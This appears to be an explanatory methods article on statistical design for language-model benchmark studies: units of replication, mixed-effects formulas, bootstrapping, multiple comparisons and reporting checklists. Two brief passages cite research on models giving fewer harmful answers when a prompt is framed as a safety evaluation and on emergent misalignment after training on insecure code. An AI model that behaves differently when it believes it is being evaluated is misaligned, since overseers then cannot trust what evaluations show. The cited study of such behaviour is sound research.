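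The ceiling depends on which judges the researchers consider acceptable. On MT-Bench it was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second connection to a model already on the panel. For the six current models alone, it was 0.798. A published reliability figure therefore means little without a description of the judges it applies to. The ceiling also depends on the scoring rules. Replacing Anand's general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised it from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, at no extra cost per call.

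Adding only judges has a similar limit. With the nine-judge panel's components and 30 questions, even unlimited judges would reach only about 0.82, which is why Anand calculates that reaching 0.80 would take 25 judges. The best designs add both questions and judges. For MT-Bench, he found that the best use of 120 calls per system was 30 questions and 4 judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions and 10 judges. One run was best at every budget he examined.

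When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, the ceiling rose nearly to 1 (0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, based on 11 systems). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

Even when the coefficient is near 1, one judge may be unable to separate similar systems. The coefficient is high partly because the systems differed widely, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Anand's variance components imply that with one judge and unlimited questions, two systems' win rates would still have to differ by about 9 percentage points to be significantly different. That is more than the median improvement of 7 points in the 53 published comparisons he collected.

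The system-by-judge term has the same form as the model term in the running example, which keeps the standard error at 2 points or more with 4 models. A study with a single judge or a single model can't estimate the corresponding term, so as data is added, its intervals keep shrinking around a value that may be wrong. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, less often than with 100.

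### What a small pilot cannot measure

A pilot measures the variation between questions and between runs fairly well, but it measures the variation between models poorly because it includes so few of them. In the 3,600-call pilot for the running example, the estimated standard deviation across questions would usually fall between 14 and 26 points, around a true value of 20. The estimate across models could range from 0 to 7.8, around a true value of 4. The estimated variation would be zero between models in about 14% of such pilots, and zero between wordings in about 40%. An estimate of zero from only three or four models or wordings is therefore no reason to add only questions.

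Even large studies have difficulty estimating the variance between systems. Anand tested 42 systems, made from 14 models with 3 prompt configurations each, and the interval for this variance was still wider than the estimate itself. He relies mainly on the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which he could estimate to within about 7% without needing that variance.

Running the pilot on cheap models saves money but adds another source of error. In Messing's simulations, projections from a cheaper, noisier type of model to a more advanced one were off by 127% to 154%, but following them meant increasing the wrong factor only 9% to 13% of the time. A pilot is more useful for deciding which factor to increase than for predicting the final error bar. When two options were almost equally good, the choice between them was close to chance, but a wrong choice then makes little difference.

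The safest response is to plan for a range of between-model spreads. The table shows results across such a range for four designs that each use 24,000 calls, with the other components of the running example unchanged.

| Design | Standard error if the spread is 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models, 3 wordings, 200 questions, 5 runs | 2.13 | 2.75 | 4.42 |
| 4 models, 5 wordings, 600 questions, 1 run | 1.64 | 2.38 | 4.20 |
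| 12 models, 5 wordings, 200 questions, 1 run | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.89 |
| 24 models, 5 wordings, 100 questions, 1 run | 2.27 | 2.38 | 2.77 |

The design with 12 models is never far from the best, so it is a sensible choice for researchers who know only that the spread is probably between 2 and 8 points. Underestimating the spread also does more harm than overestimating it. Researchers who choose 4 models and 600 questions because they expect a spread of 2 points will have a standard error of 4.20 if the spread is actually 8, compared with 2.77 for 24 models. Choosing 24 models when the spread is only 2 points raises the standard error much less, from 1.64 to 2.27.

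Trying a range of spreads can also show that no affordable design is adequate. If the spread is 8 points, for example, a team needs at least 34 models to have 80% power to detect a 4-point gain, however many questions it asks. A team that can afford only 6 models and has no evidence that the spread is small would do better to limit its claim to those 6 models and spend the rest of its budget on questions and wordings.

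## Analysing the data at the chosen level

Researchers who plan a study around a sample of models can still analyse every answer as if it were independent. The simplest way to avoid this is to follow Hurlbert's advice and enter one average per unit (here, per model) into the test.

### One gain per model

Suppose the researchers in the running example want to claim that the instruction helps models like the 4 they tested. They subtract each model's average accuracy without the instruction from its average accuracy with it, so each model's 6,000 answers become one gain. If the four gains are −1, 3, 5 and 9 points, their mean is 4 points and their standard deviation is 4.16, so the standard error is 4.16/√4 = 2.08 points. The mean gain is 1.92 standard errors, below the t threshold of 3.18 for 4 values. The p-value is 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 10.6 points.

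If several models came from the same family, the researchers would average within families first and test the family averages.

All 4 models answered the same 200 questions, so the spread between their gains does not show whether those questions happen to suit the instruction. The test's result therefore extends to new models but not to new questions. Psychologists with the same problem used to run a second test with one number per item. In the running example, that second test uses the 200 question averages and gives a standard error of 1.49 points, which makes the gain 2.7 standard errors.

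For decades, psycholinguists accepted a finding if it was significant in two tests, one across participants and one across items. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson found that either test alone can give false alarms at ten times the intended rate or more, and that requiring both to be significant did not keep false alarms at the intended rate. Each test leaves out the random variation that the other accounts for. If the two standard errors are equal and the gain is 2.1 standard errors in each test, it passes both, but it is only 1.5 standard errors once the errors are combined, which is not significant.

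Adding the squared standard errors gives a valid test for new models and new questions. Here the combined standard error is √(2.08² + 1.49²) = 2.56 points, so the gain is 1.6 standard errors. This is the idea behind min F′, which Clark proposed in 1973. Forster and Dickinson found min F′ very conservative when the items differ little or the effect varies little between people. One reason is that both standard errors include the run noise, so the sum counts it twice.

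### Random intercepts and random slopes

With three random factors, or with missing answers, averaging becomes clumsy. Most researchers then use a mixed-effects regression, usually called a mixed model, which estimates the average effect and the variance components together. Many fit it with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The most important choice for a claim about models in general is between these two formulas:

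`correct ~ instruction + (1 | model)`

`correct ~ instruction + (1 + instruction | model)`

The outcome is on the left of the tilde. The first "instruction" on the right is the average effect the researchers want to test. The brackets list what may differ between language models, and the 1 is the intercept, or baseline accuracy. The first formula has a random intercept, so some models can be more accurate than others, but it assumes that the instruction changes every model's accuracy by the same amount. The second formula adds a random slope, so that amount can also differ between models.

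Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the difference between random intercepts and random slopes with a pet-food maker who feeds two recipes to seven cats over 28 days. A random intercept accounts for some cats eating more at every meal, but only a random slope accounts for some cats preferring one recipe. The maker wants to know which recipe other cats will prefer, so the relevant uncertainty comes from how preferences vary between cats, and the sample size for that is 7 cats, not 56 meals.

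In the running example, suppose the researchers include random intercepts for models, wordings and questions but no random slopes. The regression then treats differences between the models' gains as independent noise in each answer. The standard error is about 0.5 points, so the 4-point gain appears to be 8 standard errors from zero. If the instruction had no average effect, this analysis would still report a significant one in more than 70% of studies. Barr and colleagues warn that intercept-only analyses can have "catastrophically high" false-alarm rates. Adding questions would raise the rate further, as adding beetle samples did in Hurlbert's field.

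The version that supports the broad claim has a slope for every random factor:

`correct ~ instruction + (1 + instruction | model) + (1 + instruction | wording) + (1 + instruction | question)`

If the estimated components match the true ones, the estimate's standard error is about 2.75 points, the same as in the variance formula. The threshold also has to allow for the small number of models. For ordinary regressions, the lmerTest package does this with Satterthwaite's approximation. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers often prefer a logistic regression, which works with the odds of a correct answer. Its standard intervals use 1.96 whatever the number of models, so they are too narrow when there are only a few.

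A random intercept is enough when each model is tested under only one condition, like the 72 training runs in the grammar study. It is also enough when the researchers have already subtracted the scores without the instruction from the scores with it, because the outcome is then the gain itself, and the random intercept in `gain ~ 1 + (1 | model)` lets that gain vary between models. Writing only "we treated models as random" in a methods section therefore leaves out information the reader needs.

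### The cost of adding every slope

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random slope that the design allows ("keep it maximal"). In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied that this wastes power when the effect hardly varies. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds that was the same for every person and item. The maximal regression detected the difference in 36.4% of simulations and the intercept-only regression in 45.5%. The maximal regression's false alarm rate was 3.0%, which is more cautious than the 5% level requires. Barr and colleagues had found a similar loss of power and considered it negligible.

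Matuschek and colleagues suggest starting with the maximal regression and removing terms until the fit becomes clearly worse. In their simulations, this recovered much of the lost power when the effect varied little, and its false-alarm rate was not much higher than the maximal regression's worst rate. Researchers still disagree about which policy is better. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, describes the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two main philosophies.

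For the running example the choice makes little difference. Each model's gain is an average over 3,000 pairs of answers, so run noise adds only about 0.9 points to it. A spread of 4 points between models is therefore easy to detect, and a selection rule would almost always keep the slope. The choice matters more when each model answers only a few dozen questions, because a test for variation between 4 models then has little power. If researchers remove the slope because the test found nothing, their analysis treats the data as a sample of hundreds of answers instead of a sample of 4 models. When the claim is about models in general, the slope for models should stay, and any simplification of the regression should be made elsewhere.

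The order of removal matters for the same reason. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs*, a psycholinguistic study, planned to remove the correlations between intercepts and slopes first, then the slopes, leaving only the intercepts, on the grounds that a regression without intercepts ignores the repeated measurements on each person. Barr and colleagues would remove the intercepts before the slopes. Their order is safer here because, with a balanced design, leaving out the intercept for models adds a little noise to the test, whereas leaving out the slope makes false alarms more likely.

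Another simplification keeps the protection at a lower cost:

`correct ~ instruction + (1 | model) + (1 | model:instruction)`

The last term gives each combination of model and condition its own deviation, so the gain can differ between models. The regression estimates only one extra variance and no correlation.

### Three published regressions

*DEPART*, the study of 7 models in 54 or more languages, uses a Bayesian regression in which one predictor is the number of tokens a model needs per word of a given language. The regression includes a slope for each model, so the effect of this predictor can differ between models. Its priors are weakly informative, meaning that they make extreme values unlikely in advance without ruling them out.

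Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested open-weight models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. In lme4 notation, their random terms are:

`(1 | family) + (1 | model) + (1 | variant) + (1 | language) + (1 | template) + (1 | model:language)`

The family term prevents a family with many released models from counting as many independent observations. A variant is a model with its reasoning mode on or off, so the variant term allows reasoning to help some models more than others, in the same way as the model-by-instruction term above. The last term allows a language to be unusually hard for a particular model. But no term allows the benefit of size to differ between families, so the interval for size is better suited to these families than to new ones.

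The variance components are also findings in their own right. Adding features of the languages, such as how much web text exists in each, explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to each pairing of model and language. Enevoldsen and colleagues can therefore predict how hard a language will be for models on average much better than they can predict which models will struggle with it. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the regression predicted 75%.

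In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models false dictionary entries, such as one defining the Mandarin word for "programmer" as "apple", and recorded which meaning the models used in translation. Models used the supplied meaning in 64% of responses when the sentence suited the usual meaning and in 86% when it suited the supplied one. In the regression, this change of sentence multiplied the odds of using the supplied meaning by 8.26, with an interval from 7.77 to 8.79. Wu and colleagues had to settle for a random intercept for models, which assumes that the sentence has the same effect on all nine. That is unlikely, since they also report that larger models usually responded less to the experimental conditions. The interval is reasonable for these nine models but far too narrow for models in general.

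They had tried to let the effects vary by model, but the fit was singular, meaning the software estimated some variance as exactly zero or some correlation as exactly 1 or −1. The terms they added contain 24 variances and correlations, far too many to estimate from nine models. Three of the terms could also each account for a model's overall tendency to use supplied meanings, which makes them hard to tell apart. The singular fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the effects differ between models. A regression with one extra variance for each effect might have worked.

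Singular fits can also go unnoticed. In a simulation for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a regression on questions with weakly related answers estimated both variance components as zero. This reduced it to an ordinary regression without random factors, which did not detect the grouping built into the simulation.

### What to do about a singular fit

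If a simpler regression with a slope is still singular, one option is to treat the models as fixed:

`correct ~ instruction * model + (1 + instruction | question)`

The asterisk gives each named model its own gain, and the researchers average the four gains. The result then applies to new questions in the same three wordings, and the title and abstract have to name the models or say that the result applies to the four models tested.

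A second option is to put a weakly informative prior on the between-model spread. The analysis then averages over plausible spreads instead of estimating the spread as zero. With only 4 models, though, the result can depend heavily on the prior. Take the gains of −1, 3, 5 and 9 points again, with questions and wordings fixed, and use a half-normal prior, which favours small spreads and gives little weight to spreads more than twice its scale. With a scale of 5 points, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −1.3 to 9.3. With a scale of 2 points, it runs from 0.4 to 7.6, which excludes zero. Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal regressions usually run without trouble in Bayesian software, but they leave open whether fitting one makes sense when the data cannot support it. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, are more doubtful, because the regression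 is still too complex for the data and a weak prior does not add data. Researchers who use a prior should base it on earlier studies, fix it before seeing the results and report how the results change under other priors.

The third option is to report the effect in each model, which can sometimes support a broader claim than the regression does. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues changed "means" to "may mean" in the dictionary entries, and use of the supplied meaning fell in all nine models, by between 9 and 33 percentage points. That consistency is better evidence about other models than a narrow interval that ignores differences between models. However, the nine models come from only five families, which is too few for a sign-flip test on families to reach the 5% level.

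### Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap can replace the regression if researchers resample the highest level that the claim generalises over and keep everything measured on each unit together. For a claim about new models, each resample draws 4 models with replacement, along with all of their answers. If the models belong to families and the claim covers other developers, each resample draws whole families instead. For a claim about both new models and new questions, it draws models and questions separately. A model drawn twice in one resample has to count as two models. Resampling only the questions would leave out the variation between models.

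Choosing the right level does not help much when that level has only a few members. Bootstrapping the four gains of −1, 3, 5 and 9 points gives 256 equally likely resamples. The middle 95% of their averages run from 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the bootstrap appears to show a significant gain, while the t-test on the same four numbers gives p = 0.15. The resampled averages vary too little, with a standard deviation of 1.80 points instead of 2.08, and the bootstrap has no equivalent of the t multiplier to allow for the small sample. When all four gains have the same sign, every resample has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. If each gain is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens 12.5% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is at least that high. This is also the smallest p-value that a sign-flip test can give with four models.

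Twenty units can also be too few. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently when the prompt presents a request as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 requests, each in two phrasings, and compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In a regression with clustered standard errors, the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful answers differed before and after this training, with p = 0.025. When they resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times and compared the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, the p-value was 0.18.

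The estimate was fairly stable, with the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples. Burnat and Davidson attribute the higher p-value to standard errors that became erratic because harmful answers were rare, and they treat 0.025 as the main result. Their explanation is plausible, because one request produced 29 of the trained model's 48 harmful answers, and about 36% of resamples would leave that request out. But the same weakness affects the p-value of 0.025, because clustered standard errors are unreliable with 20 groups, and more so when only a few of the groups contain harmful answers.

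The regression can also be the stricter method. For the trained model alone, Burnat and Davidson compared prompts framed as an evaluation with prompts framed as a live user's request. A test with one number per request gave p = 0.024 for harmful answers, and the clustered regression gave 0.175. The counts behind the first test are easier to interpret than either p-value. Harmful answers were less common under the evaluation framing for 6 requests, equally common for 14 and more common for none, so the direction is consistent but the evidence comes from six requests.

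### Ranking named models

Many studies are meant only to rank a list of named models. The models are then fixed and the questions are the sample, but the chance of finding a false difference grows with the number of pairs compared. Four models make 6 pairs, and 20 make 190. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing every pair at the 5% level found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The figure would have been about 26% if the six tests had been independent. It was lower because the pairs share models, so their results tend to agree.

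The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each pair. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, and in the simulation it reduced the rate of false differences to 4.2%. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

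The paper then compared six real models with about 7 billion parameters each on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 after it, with either correction method. The uncorrected results therefore include two differences that the data do not adequately support.

The paper repeated the comparison with a mixed-effects regression in which the model is fixed:

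`score ~ model + (1 | category) + (1 | category:question)`

The first regression left out the question term, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests, because the regression then accounted for all six models having answered the same questions. A random intercept for questions is therefore worth including even when it does not change the claim. With this regression, 2 of the 3 differences remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 and missed the threshold of 0.0033, but it would have passed the Holm correction, which compares the third-smallest p-value with 0.0038. A difference whose significance depends on the choice of correction is too uncertain to settle the order of two models.

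Researchers need to correct only for the comparisons they set out to make. A company testing whether one new model is better than its current one makes one comparison, even if the benchmark's leaderboard lists 50 models. A company that tests 10 candidates against its current model makes 10. In the running example, testing the average gain is one comparison, while testing each of the 4 models separately would be 4.

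Correcting for multiple comparisons does not show that a result holds for other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, had pairs of models, drawn from 11, reply to the same 10,000 forum posts. About half of their comparisons remained significant after a Holm correction, which is strong evidence that those models behave differently. The title makes the wider claim that the last stages of training matter more than the model family. The main evidence for this is four versions of one Llama model, one of which hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but only 16% of its replies to some of the others. The unit of replication for that claim is the base model from which the versions come, and the main experiment has only one.

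## What a benchmark study should report

Many papers don't report what the researchers repeated and how many times, and without that information readers can't spot a mismatch between a claim and its sample.

### Two audits of published papers

Anand audited papers that use a judge model to compare AI systems. He found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 using five search queries fixed in advance, and sampled 320 of them. A language model was able to code 312 of those, and 227 contained such a comparison. His abstract describes an audit of 628 papers, but the percentages in the table come from those 227.

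| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Version of the judge model | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which the judge sees the answers | 15.9% |

The coding model had to quote the passage behind each answer or record that the paper did not state it. To check the coding, Anand had a model from a different family code the papers again and had one person code 30 of them without seeing the models' answers. The two models agreed only moderately on whether papers mentioned repetition (Cohen's kappa 0.47), and the share that did was 15% by one model's coding and 29% by the other's. The person agreed with the first model on 29 of the 30 papers (kappa 0.89), so Anand trusts the first model. That agreement is better evidence than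 the person's total of 5 papers in 30, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 34%. The 19.8% figure may be slightly too high, because the coding counted papers that repeated a judgment only to swap the order of the answers.

The coding of uncertainty was less reliable (kappa 0.65), and Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%. The 67% probably comes from the hand-coded sample, since it equals 20 of 30 papers.

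Anand also examined whether papers that disclose more report more reliable improvements. In papers that named the judge and gave the number of questions, 14 of 35 improvements (40%) exceeded the smallest difference he considered detectable, compared with 6 of 25 (24%) in other papers. He concludes that papers that disclose more do tend to report more reliable results, but the two rates are only 1.3 standard errors apart, so the difference could easily be chance.

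An earlier audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 445 benchmarks from academic research and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, reports that Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024, and that only 16% of those they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rise from 16% to Anand's 46% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the two audits covered different kinds of paper and Anand accepted any measure of uncertainty.

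Neither percentage shows how many papers chose the right unit. A paper whose error bars reflect only reruns can count as reporting uncertainty, even if its claim is about language models in general.

### The minimum report

With six pieces of information, a reader can work out the unit of replication and judge whether it fits the claim. The table gives them for the running example, using the four gains from the previous section and some invented details about the models.

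| Information | Running example |
|---|---|
| The claim and its population | The average gain from one request for a check, for general-purpose chat models released in 2026 |
| Levels of each factor | 4 models from 4 developers, 3 wordings, 200 questions, 5 runs, 1 phrasing of the request |
| Fixed and random factors | Models, wordings, questions and runs random; phrasing of the request fixed |
| The interval and what it covers | −2.3 to 10.3 points, for new models, wordings and questions |
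| The result for each model | −1, 3, 5 and 9 points, each ±4.8 for new wordings and questions |
| The choice of models | Each developer's most used model on 1 March 2026, chosen before testing; exact versions and test dates listed |

If a study does not state which population of questions its result describes, readers may take a result for a few selected questions as a general rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an example from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The researchers who discovered the effect found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 questions they had selected and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf therefore reports each rate with the set of questions used to measure it.

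Researchers should list the levels of each factor separately because readers given only a total, such as 12,000 pairs, may treat every pair as independent. Even a count of systems can mislead, since Anand built his 42 systems from only 14 models. When he measured differences between models instead of prompt configurations, the highest reliability a single judge could reach on MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404. His benchmark scores therefore separated configurations better than they separated models.

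A study should report how many models, prompts and seeds entered the analysis, which may be fewer than planned. Some of Anand's judge models returned empty answers because he had allowed them too few tokens. A judge that fails this way can drop out of the analysis while the paper still lists it. His pairwise comparison of answers began with 12 systems and 24 questions, but only 11 systems and 19 questions had complete data in both presentation orders.

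A study should say which factors it treats as fixed, so that readers don't apply the result to models or prompt wordings that the analysis doesn't cover. If researchers use a mixed-effects model, they should report the full formula, including any random slopes.

A study should label its error bars, because the same four gains have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, a standard error of 2.1, and a 95% margin of 6.6 for the average over similar models. A reader who takes "4.0 ± 2.1" for a 95% interval will wrongly think the gain is significant. The label should also list the sources of variation included. Anand says that a careful author today resamples only the questions. He calculates that this understates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 when a single judge grades the answers, because it leaves out the differences between judges.

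Results for each model show whether the average describes most models or depends on one of them. In the running example, the average gain falls from 4.0 to 2.3 points without the model that gained 9. Readers also need these results to repeat the analysis with a different unit, for example by averaging them across models from the same developer.

If researchers choose which models to include after seeing the results, they may report only those that showed the effect. They should say when and why they chose the models, and whether they tested any others. They should also give the version and test date of each commercial model, so readers know which release the result applies to.

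It also helps to publish the score for every combination of model, wording, question and run. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on testing models that screen abstracts for literature reviews, similarly recommends publishing a confusion matrix for every model, dataset and prompt. The matrix counts each type of correct and incorrect decision, so others can calculate measures the original researchers did not report. In the running example, the complete data would fit in a spreadsheet of 24,000 rows.

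### Papers that state their unit

Nadaf's section on statistical conventions begins, "The unit of inference is the unique prompt cluster, not the individual generation", where a generation is one answer. When the result depends on whether the analysis uses clusters or a finer unit, Nadaf reports both results.

Treating answers as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow. After training on bad examples, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time in a sample of 2,100. If the answers had been independent, the 95% interval would have been 25.8% to 29.6%. The published interval is 21.3% to 34.6%, about 3.5 times as wide and roughly what 170 independent answers would give.

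The abstract also says that all the measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters. The prompt is a suitable unit of replication for claims about that model's behaviour on similar prompts. The claim in the title is not limited to that model, so supporting it would require evidence from other models.

Ding, who studied misleading sentences, writes that his models "are not a random sample of language models". He therefore interprets the pooled value as typical of the models he tested and always reports how many of them showed the effect. One table lists which of the 24 models took part in each experiment, and another gives every model's result with an interval. Ding recorded his predictions before collecting data for each confirmatory experiment and lists the ones that failed. For example, one predicted relationship appeared in only 6 of 15 models when he tested it on new sentences.

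Because the table is complete, a reader can run analyses that Ding doesn't. On the first set of sentences, the effect ranged from 0.01 to 1.16 nats (a unit of log-probability) across the 22 models, with an average of 0.72. Treating the models as independent draws gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.86. But they come from only six families, and 9 of them are Qwen models. Averaging within families first gives a mean of 0.63 and an interval of 0.31 to 0.95. This interval is more than twice as wide but still well above zero, so the positive effect doesn't depend on counting related models separately. Applying the result to other families still assumes that they resemble these six.

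A study with no replication should say so. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per condition because of limited computing resources. It says that this rules out formal statistical inference, calls its comparisons descriptive, and recommends at least five training seeds per condition before anyone draws firm conclusions. This is close to what Hurlbert recommended for experiments with one lake per treatment. However, the paper also includes exploratory t-tests that use training steps as data points, with a warning that the steps are not independent. Leaving those tests out would have been better, since readers may remember a p-value without the warning.

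### What official and professional guidance asks for

On the checklist for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, researchers indicate whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. According to the guidelines reproduced in *HelpBench* (2026), authors should state the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data. According to the version in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), they should also state whether the error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

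The request for factors of variability is close to a request for the unit of replication, but it does not use that term or require authors to say whether the factors match the claim. An author could truthfully answer that the error bars cover sampling randomness and still draw conclusions about all language models. Authors can also answer without naming a factor. For example, the justification in *HelpBench* is only that the paper reports p-values for all its comparisons.

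A "no" on the checklist can be more informative. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "no" because repeating full training runs is often too expensive, but adds that the researchers looked for the same trends with different model sizes and training setups. If a method wins in many separately trained comparisons, its success is less likely to be due to chance in a single run, but the comparisons do not show how much any one result would change with a new seed.

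Government bodies have also begun to publish guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). The document recommends running each question several times, using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It also recommends recording the model version, provider and settings. Its advice on sample size covers questions and runs, but it does not ask for the unit of replication to be named. Interpretation of results is outside its scope.

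A paper should report the number of questions used in the final evaluation, which may be smaller than the number in the benchmark. To avoid tuning a prompt to the test, the Network suggests as a starting point that evaluators use 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keep the rest for the final evaluation. In the running example, that would leave 40 to 60 of the 200 questions. A paper that kept 50 should report 50, and its standard error for a claim about models in general would rise from 2.75 to 3.76 points.

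The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. AI 800-2 is probably still a draft, since the Network's July guidance cites the draft version and NIST's list of announcements in early December 2026 shows no final one, though the list may be incomplete. In NIST AI 800-3, which is final, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark or generalized accuracy. That choice covers only questions, and researchers have to make the same choice for models and wordings.

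More specialised guidance can be more explicit. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, the calculation depends on the decision the test will inform. A team that tests a model on a random sample of abstracts to decide whether to use it on the rest of the same collection should resample without replacement, because the collection is finite. Lin's workflow for psychology, discussed earlier, is the clearest about the unit of replication and has researchers choose it before the experiment.

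### One claim rewritten three ways

Suppose the researchers in the running example had written this sentence in their abstract:

> Asking language models to check their answers improves accuracy by 4 points (n = 12,000; 95% interval 3.0 to 5.0).

The sentence generalises to all language models, but the interval treats every pair of answers as independent. If the researchers want to make a claim about the 4 models they tested, they could write:

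> Asking the four models we tested to check the answer raised accuracy on questions of this kind by an average of 4.0 points across the three prompt wordings we used (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9).

The names and versions of the models should appear nearby. If the claim also covers similar wordings, the interval includes zero, so the researchers can no longer say that the request clearly raised accuracy.

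For a claim about a population of models, they could write:

> We tested four chat models released in 2026, each from a different developer. Three scored higher when the prompt included a request to check the answer, and one scored lower. The average gain across the four was 4.0 points. The 95% interval, which accounts for variation across models, questions and wordings, runs from −2.3 to 10.3, so the average effect on models of this kind could be positive or negative.

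This version is less exciting, but readers can see from it that the study is too small to answer the general question. It also avoids the opposite mistake of reporting that the request has no effect.

For a claim about a single model, they could write:

> Model D scored 9.0 points higher on questions of this kind in similar wordings when asked to check the answer (95% interval 4.2 to 13.8).

That is accurate if the researchers planned to report on model D before they saw the results. If they picked it because it had the largest gain, they should say it was the best of four. A Bonferroni correction for four models widens the interval to about 2.3 to 15.7. The estimate of 9 points is also probably too high, since the largest of four measured gains is likely to be partly due to chance.

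### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check a finished paper with these questions:

1. To test the main claim again, would another team need new answers, new questions, new wordings, newly trained models or models from other developers?
2. How many independent examples of each of those things does the study contain, after grouping questions from the same source and models from the same family?
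3. Does the sample size behind each p-value or interval match that number?
4. Would the interval shrink towards zero if the researchers collected unlimited answers from the same models? If so, it cannot support a claim about other models.
5. Does the paper give a result for every model, and does the conclusion survive if any one of them is left out?
6. When did the researchers choose the models, wordings and benchmarks, and did they try any that they do not report?
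7. Did any models, judges or questions drop out, and could a cache have returned the same answer more than once?
8. If the paper reports no effect, was the study large enough to detect an effect that would matter?
9. Do the title and abstract make the same claim as the statistical analysis?
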